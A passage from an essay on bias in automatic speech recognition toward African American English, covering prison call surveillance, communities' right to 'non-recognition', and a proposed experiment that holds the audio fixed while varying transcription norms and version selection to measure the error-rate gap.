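All these remedies are meant to help machines understand speakers, but people whose calls a prison records may not want to be understood. The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* (2025) describes Verus, a product that uses Amazon's transcription service to search prisoners' calls for keywords. Ohio set aside $1 million for software to "transcribe and analyze all inmate phone calls". Lawsuits have accused another company, Securus, of recording confidential calls between prisoners and their lawyers. Securus settled some of the lawsuits and denies recording such calls on purpose.

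Scripps News reports that Securus has also built an AI model from years of prisoners' calls and messages, and that the company's president says the model can detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". The campaigner Bianca Tylek, quoted by Prison Phone Justice, objects that the company charges prisoners for their calls and collects their data without paying them for it.

More accurate transcription could increase the number of innocent people under suspicion. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 harmless calls contain a listed word, such as "shoot" from someone talking about photographs. A recogniser that catches the word 60 per cent of the time flags 30 of these calls. It also flags 10 others in which it mistook another word for "shoot". An improved version catches the word 90 per cent of the time and makes only 3 such mistakes:

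before: 30 + 10 = 40 innocent calls flagged

after: 45 + 3 = 48 innocent calls flagged

Cunningham and colleagues argue that communities should be able to choose "non-recognition", meaning that a system does not transcribe or keep certain speech. An accuracy goal cannot account for this choice. If a system deliberately writes nothing, every word in the reference transcript counts as deleted, so its word error rate (WER) is 100%, the same as if it had tried to transcribe the speech and recognised none of it.

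Poor recognition does not reliably protect people, because its mistakes can also put them under suspicion and some systems can identify a speaker without understanding the words. Stan reports in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (2026) that the company behind Verus launched a product in July 2026 that identifies the voices on prison calls. Kimery reports in *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* (2026) that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement wants similar technology for people in detention and those who call them.

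It is also unclear who could refuse on behalf of all AAE speakers. In Liang and Wassink's Atlanta group, 62 per cent were willing to give voice samples to improve recognition, 31 per cent said maybe and 7 per cent said no. A deaf person may depend on captions that a neighbour sees as a threat. Limiting particular uses would suit both better than accepting or rejecting recognition outright. For example, a licence could allow captions and dictation but forbid call monitoring. That would require control over the finished recogniser, which owning the recordings does not guarantee.

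The right to refuse does not really follow from the concept of the white listening subject. Flores and Rosa object to listeners who hear deficiency in competent speech, but a surveillance system may harm speakers because it recognizes their speech perfectly. Cunningham and colleagues support refusal mainly with work on surveillance and data extraction, and anyone who values privacy and consent could reach the same conclusion.

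### Could engineers have thought of all this anyway?

A sceptic can fairly say that almost everything on this list has another source. McNamara and colleagues borrowed the idea of scoring against multiple references from machine translation, and earlier researchers had already applied it to Arabic dialects. A manager who wanted the product to be accurate for every customer and respected their privacy could adopt the whole list without knowing Flores and Rosa's work.

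Defenders of the "white listening subject" concept can answer that engineers had most of these tools, and CORAAL to test on, but seldom used them for AAE. A theory that tells people where to look can be useful even if they could have looked there without it, but that doesn't mean it makes a prediction. The case for the concept would be stronger if changing the norms of the people who build these systems narrowed the error gap while the recordings stayed the same.

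### An experiment with the audio held fixed

Researchers could test this by recording AAE speakers and mainstream speakers in similar conditions and preparing two transcripts of everything. One would keep each speaker's grammar, and the other would follow a typical company's habits, including any added verbs. They would then train two copies of the same recogniser on the same audio, repeat the training several times to average out chance, and test both copies on new speakers. The quantity of interest is

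effect of the rules = gap with tidied transcripts − gap with faithful transcripts

where each gap is the WER for AAE speakers minus the WER for mainstream speakers. An account based only on hours of AAE predicts an effect of about zero, since both copies heard the same hours. The inherited and institutional readings predict a positive effect.

The copy trained on faithful transcripts would have an automatic advantage when scored against faithful references, as Rev's verbatim setting did in the podcast test. Researchers should therefore count added verbs separately and calculate the gap only on words that both transcripts share. If the faithful copy also recognised "pastor" more often in "he a pastor", the rules would have affected how well the system recognised the speech, not just how it wrote it down.

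Wagner and colleagues' work suggests that the first part would succeed. As they raised the share of verbatim transcripts in training, their untagged models went from omitting hesitations to transcribing them, and were inconsistent at intermediate shares. But they did not compare groups of speakers, so their results don't show how the gap between groups would change.

The researchers could also leave the transcripts alone and change how they choose a version for release. Training produces many slightly different versions of a recogniser. Suppose that AAE makes up a tenth of the words in the company's test:

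| Version | WER, mainstream | WER, AAE | Overall WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0% | 14.0% | 6.80% | 8.0 points |
| B | 6.4% | 11.0% | 6.86% | 4.6 points |

A company that looks only at the overall figure will release version A, while one that cares about AAE will release version B, which has a much smaller gap but is 0.4 points worse for mainstream speakers. If real versions differ this much, and the difference holds up on new speakers, then the makers' priorities affect the gap independently of the data. If all the versions have nearly the same gap, a release test can only show that the company needs more recordings.

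Choosing different training recordings from the same pool, as Garg and colleagues did with their classifier, would be a less decisive test. It changes how much AAE the system learns from, so an improvement would also fit the view that the errors come from a shortage of AAE training data.

Even a large effect would not show that the norm is specifically white. To test this, the experiment would need white speakers of another nonstandard variety, such as Appalachian English, with the same two kinds of transcript. If tidying their grammar harmed recognition as much, standard language ideology would explain the result just as well. Researchers could also give transcribers identical recordings of nonstandard sentences and tell half of them that the speaker was Black and half that he was white. If the transcribers who were told he was Black corrected him more often, and a recogniser trained on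 their transcripts added more verbs than one trained on the other group's, then the transcribers' beliefs about the speaker's race would have affected the recogniser's output.
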